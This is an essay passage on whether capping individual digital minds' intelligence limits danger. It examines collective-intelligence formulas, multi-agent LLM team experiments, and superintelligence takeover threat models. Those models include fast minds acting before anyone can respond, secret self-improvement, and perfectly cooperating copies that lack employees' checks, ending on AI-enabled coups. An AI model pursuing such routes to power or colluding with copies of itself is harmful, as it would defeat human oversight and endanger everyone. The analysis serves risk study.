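A defender of the cap could say that collective power has mostly grown slowly enough for everyone to adjust. Sometimes it has hardly grown at all. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes a study of 11,667 stone artifacts made over about 95,000 years and found in a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. The typical number of blows needed to make one stayed the same throughout.

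But much of that slowness comes from how humans pass on knowledge. We have to put what we know into words, and someone else has to spend years learning it. Genewein and colleagues expect that artificial minds could share what they learn much faster, because they can copy memories directly and read each other's records in bulk. In Henrich's model, perfect copying reduces α to zero, so even a tiny population would never lose a skill. If the copies also never differed, β would be zero too, and nothing would improve. Digital persons would also start with everything humans have already written down, so they wouldn't need another 60,000 years to reach the equivalent of a Manhattan Project, and three years may be a better guide to the timescale.

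The spread of knowledge has been a more reliable protection. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite data from 166 countries over 200 years showing that new technologies spread faster over time, which tends to shrink one society's lead over others. An upload that improves itself in secret doesn't have the reason to share knowledge that societies have.

Knowledge doesn't always spread in time to protect the people who lack it. The British began to settle Tasmania in 1803, and within about thirty years, violence, disease and forced removal had left very few Aboriginal people on the main island, though their descendants survive. The colonists had guns, ships and an empire behind them because they belonged to a much larger network of people, not because they had better brains. Disease did part of the damage, so superior knowledge doesn't explain all of it, but it is hard to see how a ceiling on individual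 intelligence would have protected the Tasmanians.

Another problem with treating history as a trial of the cap is that individuals changed too. Scores on intelligence tests rose substantially in many countries during the twentieth century. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that collective brains make their members better at thinking, or at least better equipped for the problems around them, and they report that the average American knows about ten times as many words as a person in a small-scale society. Genewein and colleagues similarly call human performance a moving target, because education and textbooks keep raising it.

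All of this growth would have been possible under a cap on brain size, so history is evidence about that kind of cap and only partly about a cap on ability. By 2000, most people would have violated a cap on ability set at the average test score of 1900, even though nobody had enlarged their brains.

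## How much does a group gain by adding minds of the same capacity?

People with much the same brains have become far more powerful together over 60,000 years, but we can't infer from that history how much the thousandth member of a group adds. The gain depends on how the group combines its members' work. A thousand people may divide one job, each attempt the whole job, or vote on an answer. The gain is very different in each case, and each has a fairly simple formula.

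Most of the measurements come from teams of AI agents, language models that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. Whether or not these agents resemble persons, they are minds of a sort, and researchers can copy them exactly to enlarge a team without changing how able each member is.

### Dividing the work

Suppose N equally able workers can divide a fraction p of a job among themselves, while the steps in the rest of it have to follow one another. If one worker would take a day to do everything, the sequential part still takes 1 − p of a day, and the divisible part now takes p/N of a day. The group therefore finishes faster than one worker by a factor of

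speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much faster a program will run on more processors. If 90 percent of the job is divisible, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast. The speedup can never reach ten times, because the sequential tenth of the job takes the same time however many workers there are. Reorganizing the job so that 99 percent of it is divisible would help far more than adding the last nine hundred workers did, since the same thousand workers would then finish 91 times as fast as one.

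Running one mind faster also speeds up the sequential steps. For the job that is 90 percent divisible, a thousand capped workers finish about as quickly as one worker running at ten times normal speed.

Amdahl's law describes how much sooner a group can finish a fixed job. A growing organization often takes on more jobs instead, and if those jobs are independent, a thousand workers do a thousand times as much as one.

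The law also ignores the time that workers spend coordinating, so we should expect real teams to fall short of its predictions. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of one to five copies of the same model. Each team was given twenty small programming tasks. Eighteen of the tasks were independent in the most divisible version, while sixteen depended on other tasks in the least divisible version.

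The speed-ups followed the order the law predicts, and teams gained almost nothing on the least divisible version. On the most divisible version, the typical speed-up was about 2.2, while the law's limit is 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. The teams fell significantly short of the limit, although the shortfall for one of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was small enough to be chance. The researchers had assigned the tasks in advance to keep coordination simple. When the agents had to choose their own tasks, they also made conflicting changes and lost time to messages and slow teammates.

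### Trying many times

Some problems don't divide well, but many people can still attempt them separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose a mind has a one in a thousand chance of solving some problem. With a thousand such minds, the chance that at least one solves it is 63 percent, and with five thousand it is 99 percent. A large enough group of poor problem solvers can therefore look like one brilliant problem solver.

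Adding members only helps if each has some real chance of success, q. If q is one in a million, five thousand attempts have about a 0.5 percent chance of producing a success, and if q is zero, more attempts don't help. The claim that ten thousand average physicists would have failed to invent general relativity is in effect a guess that q was extremely small.

The group also has to recognize the successful attempt among thousands of failures. Mathematicians can do this unusually well with Lean, software that checks proofs written as computer code. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the others, so an AI model can propose thousands of flawed arguments without doing any harm. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement being proved is the problem people wanted to solve. Few other fields have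 a check this reliable, and Lean can't check a company's strategy.

Without a reliable checker, the gain can be much smaller than the formula suggests. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) had eight copies of a model answer the same difficult search questions separately, then had another copy read all eight attempts and submit one. This raised the share of correct answers from 19.3 percent for a single copy to 35.8 percent. With independent attempts and a perfect checker, it would have reached 82 percent. On a set of command-line programming tasks, the same method raised the score only from 48.3 to 49.4 percent.

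Some of this shortfall probably comes from the last copy choosing badly. The rest comes from the formula's assumption that the attempts are independent. Some questions are harder than others, so if one copy gets a question wrong, the other seven are likely to get it wrong too.

### Voting

When nobody can check the answers, a group can vote on them. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in the eighteenth century how well this should go. Suppose an odd number N of voters choose between two options, and each voter independently has a probability r of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

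P = Σ C(N, k) r<sup>k</sup> (1 − r)<sup>N − k</sup>, summed over every k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98 percent of the time. As the group grows, the probability approaches certainty.

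When members are usually wrong, the same arithmetic makes the group less accurate than any one of them. If each of 101 voters is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 2 percent of the time.

Condorcet's result is remarkable because each of these voters is a poor judge alone, but it depends on their mistakes being independent. In the chess game against Magnus Carlsen, for example, extra voters would not have helped the crowd avoid a bad bishop move if the move had tempted them too.

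### When everyone makes the same mistakes

Shared-error correlation, written ρ, measures how far the members of a group are right and wrong on the same questions. At 0, one member's mistakes tell you nothing about another's. At 1, the members are always right together and wrong together. A group of N members with correlation ρ provides as much evidence as a smaller number of independent minds, called its effective team size:

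effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where you learn less from interviewing ten people in one family than from interviewing ten strangers. The derivation starts with the average of N independent judgments, whose variance is a single judgment's variance divided by N. Correlation between the judgments multiplies this variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The effective team size is the number of independent judgments whose average would have that larger variance.

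If the correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.5, ten minds count as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand count as about two. The effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, however many members join. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand minds count as fewer than ten. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law with ρ in place of 1 − p, the sequential share of the work, so shared errors limit a group's judgment as sequential steps limit its speed.

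How often the majority is right depends on how the members share their errors, as well as on the correlation. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a model in which the members all act as one voter with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently. With ρ at 0.5 and voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, even a very large group is right only 80 percent of the time. If the group instead voted like two independent people who toss a coin when they disagree, it would be right 60 percent of the time, no better than one of them. Both results are far below the near certainty that Condorcet predicted.

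*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures how much copies of AI models agree, using 44 combinations of model, task and form of communication. The title refers to Ringelmann's finding that people pulling together each pull less hard. In the main experiment, up to thirty copies of a small model answered questions alone, then saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. The copies' answers were never more varied than those of about 1.2 independent minds on difficult multiple-choice exam questions, 1.8 on arithmetic word problems and 1.2 on graduate-level science questions.

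On the exam questions, the correlation between copies was already about 0.97 before they saw any other answers, so discussion could hardly make them more alike. On the word problems, it rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after discussion. Without discussion, thirty copies produced about six answers' worth of variety on the word problems, but that variety can include many different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna counted only whether answers were right or wrong, adding copies soon stopped helping on these problems too.

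Copies of a model that only reviewed their own earlier answers scored within 3 percentage points of copies that debated, so most of the apparent benefit of discussion came from that review. Only mixing models from three different developers raised the limit on performance.

Most of these models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which makes them small by current standards. Stronger models might disagree more usefully, and copies of a digital person who spent years in different jobs might come to make different mistakes. The results are a better guide to freshly made copies answering the same question. (Such copies may also share motives, which is a separate problem from sharing errors.)

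High correlation also matters much less when members divide up work. A thousand identical copies can each design a different part of an airliner, even if they would all overlook the same flaw when reviewing the finished plans.

### One agent or several on the same budget

A team of agents normally uses more computing power than a single agent, and may do better for that reason alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, avoided this problem by giving single agents and teams the same total budget, tools and instructions. They compared 260 configurations across six sets of tasks.

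The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, which divides into separate pieces, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. In a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39 and 70 percent. When the total computing budget is fixed, each team member has less computing power than a single agent would. A single agent also remembers everything it has seen, while a team member knows what its colleagues have learned only from their messages.

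Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could already do a task more than about 45 percent of the time. A capable agent leaves less for other agents to improve, but the team still has to coordinate. Teams also tended to spread mistakes. By the paper's measure, errors were 17.2 times the single-agent level in teams whose members worked separately and unchecked, and 4.4 times in teams whose coordinator checked the work.

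These are tendencies more than laws. Kim and colleagues' statistical model accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87 percent of the configurations held back for testing.

A team can also get worse as it grows, even when its budget grows too. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss a question in turn for three rounds. Adding copies never helped the small models. With the large models, performance typically improved with a few added copies, peaked and then declined.

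To test whether scores fell because the conversations had become too long for the models to follow, the researchers padded them all to the same length with filler. One large model still scored 61 percent in abstract algebra with two copies, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. The researchers asked only 17 questions in each subject, three times each, so the drop from four copies to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. But the rise and fall appeared in several subjects and in both families of large models, so it is unlikely to be only noise.

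### A company of copies

None of these teams had much practice working together. Zarov and colleagues describe Avalon-M1-Mini, a model that the company General Reasoning trained specifically for organizational work. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. They all run on the same model, so a "data engineer" differs from a "quantitative analyst" only in its instructions and in what it has seen so far. The agents share files and a message board, and they can read each other's work.

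During training, the researchers rewarded every member for the organization's total result without trying to judge each member's contribution. They also set a time limit so that organizations would benefit from working in parallel. As training progressed, the chief executives began to hire more lead engineers and more reviewers.

With eight hires, the score on a set of olympiad-level proof problems rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent. Across 16 sets of tasks, the organization did better than a single agent on 12 and worse on four, with an average gain of 3.6 percentage points. The table shows four of these sets and two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as much as the whole organization. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy chose among their answers.

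| Task | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, same amount of writing | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional office work | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Searching for hard-to-find facts | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line programming | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

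The best group size depends on the task. Professional work kept improving up to eight specialists, while proofs peaked at four and command-line programming never benefited from adding more. This is partly because coordination took 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight. On long software and trading projects, the number of lines of code grew roughly as N<sup>0.41</sup>, where N is the number of specialists, so eight wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Zarov and colleagues warn that the exponent may be too low because N leaves out the chief executive.

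Much of the organization's advantage came from extra thinking rather than from having several minds. On tasks where the organization had beaten a single agent, one agent that wrote as much as the organization recovered about four fifths of the gain. On proofs, that agent scored almost exactly the same as the organization.

The organization mainly saved time. It reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed, taking 48 minutes on a typical proof problem instead of 132. These times are calculated by assuming that each agent writes at a fixed speed. They fit Amdahl's law reasonably well. Between 26 and 50 percent of what the organization wrote was on its longest chain of dependent steps, which would make it two to four times as fast as one agent writing the same amount.

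A team of able members doesn't always work well. When the researchers put two other models into the same organizational structure, each did worse on 12 of the 16 sets of tasks than it had alone. Zarov and colleagues suggest that these models may not have learned to use the structure. All of this comes from the company's own tests of a fairly small model with at most nine agents, so we can infer little from it about organizations of thousands.

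### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI has reported using a far larger group. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces that an internal AI system solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow by proving that an initially smooth flow can break down in a finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 working at once. They took about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models write. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Zarov and colleagues assume, a single agent would need about 82 years to write that much.

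The proof is probably correct, but this isn't completely settled. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed it was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed in October that the version OpenAI had checked in Lean didn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the mismatch unlikely to be fatal, because Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

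Even if the proof is sound, it is hard to say how much the number of agents contributed. The model was also new and, according to OpenAI, significantly better at mathematics than the company's current product. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 100 agents had already settled a related problem in roughly 50 hours.

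A much smaller group may also have gone further. OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid pushed by an outside force. In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof that needs no such force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as a stronger result. By then they had worked on closely related problems with AI tools for nearly a year, and they could also read OpenAI's proof. As of late November, they had not released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

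The episode shows that thousands of agents can work on one hard problem and finish within days, but fewer agents might have been enough.

### When the larger mind is forbidden

Anyone with a large amount of computing power can use it to run one large agent or many small ones. Liu and colleagues work out when the group is the better choice for questions with two possible answers.

They start with how far a single agent beats guessing. An agent that is right 52 percent of the time has a lead of 2 percentage points over chance. If an agent uses an amount x of computing power, its lead is roughly kx<sup>β</sup>, where k is a constant and β is the single-agent exponent. (This β is unrelated to the one in Henrich's model.) A larger β means an agent makes better use of extra computing power. If β is 0.5, for example, giving the agent four times as much computing power doubles its lead.

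Now suppose the owner divides a total budget B among B/x agents of that size and combines their votes. The group's lead grows with the number of members raised to a power s, the organization exponent. Leaving out the cost of messages, this gives

group's lead = kx<sup>β</sup>(B/x)<sup>s</sup> = kB<sup>s</sup>x<sup>β − s</sup>

On a fixed budget, the group beats a single larger agent only when s exceeds β. The exponent on x is then negative, so using more, smaller agents increases the lead. If s is less than β, the owner should put everything into one agent.

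The value of s depends on how well the group is organized. One coordinator can't read a thousand reports, so a large group needs layers. Suppose agents vote in threes, and each trio passes its majority answer to a layer above that votes the same way. If their errors are independent and their messages arrive intact, each layer multiplies a small lead by 1.5 while tripling the number of agents needed, so s is about 0.37. If the members of each trio share errors with a correlation of 0.5, each layer multiplies the lead by only 1.25, and s falls to about 0.2.

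Poor communication can reverse the effect. If the group loses so much information between layers that the multiplier falls below 1, the lead shrinks at every layer, and a large enough group does no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues call the change from growth to collapse a phase transition.

They tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions, and β and s still have to be measured for each kind of agent and task. The formulas also hold only while the lead is small, because a group's accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

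Liu and colleagues don't discuss legal limits on minds, but their model offers a rough guide to what such limits would do. Suppose β is 0.5 and s is 0.25, so that one larger agent is clearly the better use of computing power. Suppose also that the largest mind the law allows is right 52 percent of the time on a question, and its owner has a hundred times as much computing power available. Using all of it for one enlarged mind would multiply the lead over 50 percent by ten, so that mind would be right about 70 percent of the time. Using it for a hundred capped minds would multiply the lead by only 3.2, so the group would be right about 56 percent of the time.

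The owner has no reason to form the group unless a cap makes the enlarged mind illegal. In that case, 56 percent is still better than 52, and s has to exceed only zero instead of β because the group no longer has to outperform a larger agent. A cap on individuals therefore pushes computing power into groups even when groups use it less efficiently.

The cap still gives some protection. To match the enlarged mind in this example, the owner would need 10,000 capped minds, which together take a hundred times as much computing power. How much the cap protects therefore depends on who can obtain that much. It would be much less effective against a state, or against anyone if computing power became a hundred times cheaper.

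In experiments with fixed budgets, Kim and colleagues found that teams often waste computing power that a single agent could use better. This won't deter an owner who isn't allowed to give that power to a single agent. The declines that Li and colleagues found matter more, because the extra members made the result worse in absolute terms. Even so, an owner can keep each discussion small and put the remaining minds to work on other problems.

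The gain also depends heavily on what the cap limits. If it limits only how much computing power a mind may use at any moment, a capped mind can still think about a problem for longer. In the Avalon experiments, thinking longer recovered most of the organization's gain, and hiring eight colleagues mainly brought the result sooner. If the cap limits the total amount of thinking a mind may do on one task, a group is the only legal way to do more.

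A group of identical copies that pools its members' judgments would eventually stop gaining from new members, because their shared errors limit how accurate the pooled judgment can be. Its owner would then do better to add minds of different origins, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did when they mixed models from three developers.

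## What could one enlarged mind do that a group could not?

A defender of the individual cap can admit that capped minds will form powerful groups. But to justify the cap, she needs some dangerous ability that one enlarged mind would have and no number of capped minds could match.

Arbital's comparison of corporations with superintelligences lists several possible advantages of a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to turn everything into paperclips. This AI could think faster, use one very large brain, improve its own basic algorithms, find strategies no human has imagined, and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. But the corporations in the comparison are staffed by humans, and an organization of digital persons might not have the same weaknesses.

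### Speed and size

A digital person running at a thousand times human speed would do eight hours of work in 29 seconds and a year of thinking in less than nine hours. She could finish planning and acting before anyone else realized something was wrong. Speed would also magnify a small lead. If her project were two months ahead of its nearest rival, she could do about 167 years of thinking before the rival reached the point where she started.

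Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares a corporation to a disk sent through the mail, which carries a lot of data but takes days to arrive. He thinks this slowness is a big part of why we can control corporations, since even governments are sometimes quick enough to deal with them.

Organizations can partly make up for being slow by preparing. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The employee who tries to stop the thief reacts no faster than anyone else would, but the company may have spent months working out its procedures. Such preparation doesn't help much against an attack nobody foresaw.

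*Superintelligence 5* also suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, because it can work through the parts of a job one after another without explaining anything to colleagues. The group can't always match the fast mind, because it can't speed up a job whose steps must be done in order. Members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

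A cap removes this advantage only if it limits speed. A ceiling on untimed test scores wouldn't limit speed, since a mind sped up a thousand times may give the same answers as before.

Some problems may need one large brain whose parts exchange much more information than colleagues can. Linguists estimate that speech carries about 39 bits a second, while about 200 million nerve fibers connect the two halves of a human brain. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that human thinking depends on the brain even when people work in groups and use technology, so the brain's limits on memory and communication also limit groups.

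It is hard to say which problems need a bigger brain, but one candidate is noticing a pattern among many ideas at once. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five items, and although we can write down more, we still have to know which notes to look at together. But a larger working memory might need much more processing. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a mind may have to try its ideas in every possible order. Five items have 120 orders and nine have 362,880, which would help explain why our working memory is so small.

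A cap on size would remove this advantage, provided capped minds communicate about as slowly as people do. If they could exchange thoughts as quickly as the two halves of a brain do, it might be unclear whether they were separate minds.

### Redesigning oneself

The self-improvement in Bostrom's takeover scenario goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who expected an "intelligence explosion" once a machine far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity, including designing machines.

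Companies can also use their abilities to improve their abilities, but no company has undergone an intelligence explosion. Arbital's explanation is that a company consists almost entirely of people, and it can't rewrite their brains. It can only change things like procedures and incentives, and its attempts often just create more bureaucracy.

An organization of digital persons wouldn't have this limitation, because its members are software. It could edit a thousand copies of one employee, test them all and keep the best. If people obeyed the cap, this process would stop at the ceiling. But if the cap limited only computing power, the organization could keep looking for designs that do more with the same amount.

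The cap therefore does less to prevent an intelligence explosion than it seems to. A human company can't take the first step towards one, but an organization of capped digital persons might know how to take every step and would have to be stopped from doing so.

### Strategies that nobody has imagined

Arbital argues that people can generally foresee the kinds of things a corporation might do, because its plans come from human minds much like their own. A much smarter mind might find tactics that no human had thought of, and its opponents couldn't prepare for them.

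Miles uses a toy model to show why adding people doesn't solve this. Suppose everyone in a company proposes one strategy and the company uses the best. If proposal quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of ten proposals will average about 131, the best of a hundred 150, the best of a thousand 165, and the best of a million 197. (Miles reads lower figures off his simulation, but the figures here follow from the curve he describes.) Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before.

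Even this is too optimistic, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and someone has to recognize which idea is best. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to a human commentator but turned out to be very strong. Miles thinks a company of human Go players would never have made that move, and that the people in charge would have turned it down even if an employee had suggested it.

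Grace (2022) makes a similar point about mathematics in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, although she is criticizing the usual arguments for danger from AI. If several people can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten, then human society can't solve one either. An AI that could solve one would be only slightly better than the best human, but it would beat all of humanity at this task.

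The claim that a group cannot solve a problem too hard for any of its members assumes that nobody can break the problem into easier ones or build a tool to solve it. Arbital suggests, as one example, that a superhuman mind might solve protein folding and use the knowledge to make its own organisms. In 2020 DeepMind, a group of ordinary humans, largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes with a program called AlphaFold. Making a dangerous new organism is much harder than predicting a protein's shape, but AlphaFold is still a reason to be careful about calling anything impossible for a group.

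A cap would keep each mind's strategies roughly within what others could think of. Some plans would still surprise people, as human plans do now, but other capped minds would have a fair chance of understanding what was happening.

### Cooperation

A corporation's employees have their own interests, and this protects the rest of us. Arbital gives the example of a company that assassinates a rival's chief executive. Shareholders would get most of the profit, while the people who carried out the plan would risk prison. Employees may also refuse to do something monstrous.

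A paperclip maximizer avoids the conflicts of interest found in organizations because all its copies have the same goal of making paperclips. It can run more copies whenever it gets more computing power, and none of them needs a bonus as an incentive or is deterred by the risk of going to jail for acting on the group's behalf.

If copies of a digital person would cooperate perfectly when enlarged, capping each at human-level intelligence would not itself make them cooperate less. Real copies might not be so selfless, though, since each might prefer that another take a risk.

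### Why a million chimpanzees do not add up to a human

Bostrom bases his argument for quality superintelligence on differences between existing minds. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours and its neurons are about as fast, but a million chimpanzees could not prove a theorem or plan a trip to the moon. Similarly, ten people who can't recognize faces won't gain that ability by working together, although they may identify people from clues such as hair and clothes.

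An artificial mind might be able to do things that no group of humans could, if there are useful abilities that every human lacks and that adding more humans can't supply. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes one of Bostrom's suggestions for how this could happen. Humans have powerful built-in machinery for vision but rely on slow general reasoning for many other tasks. A digital mind might have machinery for programming or strategy that is as good as ours is for vision.

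*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that a single agent with all human abilities would on average outperform any one person, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. A group of specialists can already cover many fields, so quality superintelligence has to mean more than being good at many things.

The comparison with chimpanzees depends on why humans are so much more powerful than they are. Grace, like Muthukrishna and Henrich, thinks the main reason is that we share and accumulate discoveries. In her view, human-level intelligence alone gets you almost nothing, or "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." The crucial difference might then be whatever lets us communicate and learn from one another, which digital persons under a cap would already have.

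Bostrom points to isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who are far more capable than other animals without belonging to a giant network of minds. This suggests that the human brain matters. But even a small band inherits techniques from earlier generations, so it isn't a clean test of what individual brains can do.

Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) gives another reason to doubt the comparison. Chimpanzees have no theories about how minds like ours work, while humans have physics, game theory and evolutionary theory, which apply even to much greater minds. We could predict, for example, that different parts of a vast computing system would probably compete for its limited resources. This difference is real, but it might not help much in a conflict, since someone who knows the rules of chess and game theory still can't predict the champion's next move.

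The Einstein example from AISafety.info has a similar weakness. A commenter on *The myth of the myth of the lone genius* agrees that committees couldn't have made many great discoveries, but thinks somebody else would probably have found relativity within 10 or 20 years. If so, losing one exceptional mind would delay a discovery rather than prevent it, though the delay could still be decisive in a race for power.

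Chimpanzees show that some thinking is impossible for simpler minds, however many there are. But that doesn't mean a larger mind could think things that no group of humans could, because language and writing may have removed the obstacle that keeps chimpanzees from combining their thoughts.

### Dividing a large thought into small steps

There is a general argument that no such threshold exists. A person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. If a larger mind is a computation, people could in principle work out everything it would think, without understanding any of it.

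In practice this would be hopelessly slow. Suppose the larger mind performs 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second and each person can do one. Eight billion people working without rest would need about 35 hours to reproduce one second of its thought, even if they never had to wait for one another. Digital persons could use ordinary computers to do the steps faster, but those computers would then be running the larger mind, which the cap forbids.

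So the steps have to be large enough for people to contribute their own intelligence. The research organization Ought used the name "factored cognition" for breaking difficult thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. In a closely related proposal, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a person who answers a question with the help of copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. If everyone asks ten copies and the questions go down five levels, 111,111 people take part, and none of them has to understand the whole problem.

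Tests with AI models show that some long tasks do divide this way. In 2025 researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks one at a time. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model was given little more than the current position and chose a single move. Repeated votes on each move caught the mistakes, and the full solution had no errors. Without a check like this, even a model that is wrong once in a thousand moves would have almost no chance of making a million moves without a mistake.

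But the models already had a strategy for solving the puzzle, so the experiment tested whether they could carry out a plan, not whether they could think of one.

In 2021, OpenAI tried a less tidy task, summarizing whole books. It trained a model to summarize short passages, then summarize the summaries until it had one for the whole book. A few of the results were about as good as a person's, but most were worse, and many read like lists of events. The model was fairly weak by today's standards, so we can't attribute all of the problems to dividing the task. Still, dividing a novel causes trouble because a small detail in chapter two may not seem worth mentioning until you know the ending.

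Critics of factored cognition have a similar worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that many people who each think about a problem briefly can replace one person who gradually comes to understand it. Somebody also has to decide how to split the problem, and if the problem is really new, that may be most of the work of solving it. Supporters can reply that people can divide this decision too, but nobody has shown that this works for the hardest cases.

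Capped digital persons face less difficulty than people who get ten minutes each, because they can spend years on one problem, as human scientists do. The only open question is whether some thoughts would not fit in a human-level mind even after years of study, and we have no confirmed example of one.

### Why corporations have not destroyed us

Grace's most direct challenge to the fear of superhuman minds is a comparison with corporations. In her summary, the usual argument is roughly that superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, that most of those goals will be bad for us, and that the systems will be powerful enough to take control. She then applies the same argument to corporations, which pursue goals that are not quite what humanity wants and can do things far beyond any individual. If the argument works, corporations should be about to take control of the future or destroy it,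 but most people don't think they are.

Corporations may well be less dangerous for good reasons, such as that people run them or that they aren't smart or coherent enough. Grace argues that anyone making the argument about AI then needs to give those reasons and explain why they don't apply to AI.

Some people accept the comparison and worry about both AI and large corporations. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a forum discussion of her essay, suggests that people who are especially afraid of AI might be almost as afraid of large corporations.

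*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that Grace chose the wrong organizations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals, have apparently come close to using them many times, and have caused great disasters. Companies might have done the same if governments had let them keep nuclear weapons. But no government has ruled everybody or lasted forever. The post concludes that it isn't clear whether the record of governments supports or weakens the argument about AI.

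The most common reply to Grace is that human organizations can grow only so powerful. Each contains only a small part of humanity, its members want different things, and they lose a lot of time coordinating. Arbital adds that a corporation has to deal with governments, rivals and trading partners whose people think as fast as its own and are at least as intelligent.

Miles sees much the same strengths and weaknesses in corporations as Arbital does, but an AI might have none of the weaknesses.

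These replies give good reasons why the history of corporations shouldn't reassure us about an uncapped AI. They are less reassuring about an organization of capped digital persons. The cap would keep its members at about the same speed and intelligence as the people watching them, but it wouldn't preserve other limits that help keep corporations safe. Copying could make the organization larger than any company, and perhaps larger than humanity, and its members might all want the same things.

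### The dangers that need a larger mind

An attack that is over before anyone can respond depends on speed of thought. So does a secret project that fits a century of research into a few weeks, unless the work can be split among many workers unusually well. A plan that looks harmless to every human expert depends on the quality of the thinking behind it. These are the dangers an individual cap is best suited to prevent, and they are serious because the usual defenses against powerful organizations take time and require some understanding of what is going on.

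Self-improvement is a mixed case, because a group of capped minds might also manage it, though more slowly than one enlarged mind could.

Many other ways of gaining power don't need a mind above human level. People have already developed terrible weapons, run secret police forces, bought up whole industries and won wars. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took years and a huge workforce even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on it. She thinks an AI only somewhat smarter than a human would face the same problem, and that whether AI systems could take over probably depends on how much thinking they can do in total. They probably couldn't if they were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were together as capable as a million human civilizations.

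A group's total intelligence can grow without limit while every mind in it stays under the cap. The cap would make it more likely that other minds could understand such a group and compete with its members one-on-one as equals. But if the group controlled most of the world's computing power, it would also have most of the minds.

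## Is a group of copies more dangerous than a firm of different people?

A corporation's employees may refuse orders, resign or call a reporter, but copies of one digital person might do none of this, even if each copy is no cleverer than an ordinary employee. A cap on individual intelligence would treat a thousand copies just like a firm of a thousand different people, so it would not account for any extra danger from the copies.

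### What holds human organizations back

Seizing power usually takes many people. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to occupy the capital, officials to issue his decrees and workers to keep the electricity running. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that this need for cooperation spreads power through a society and restrains even dictators, who can't govern without the support of key groups such as the army.

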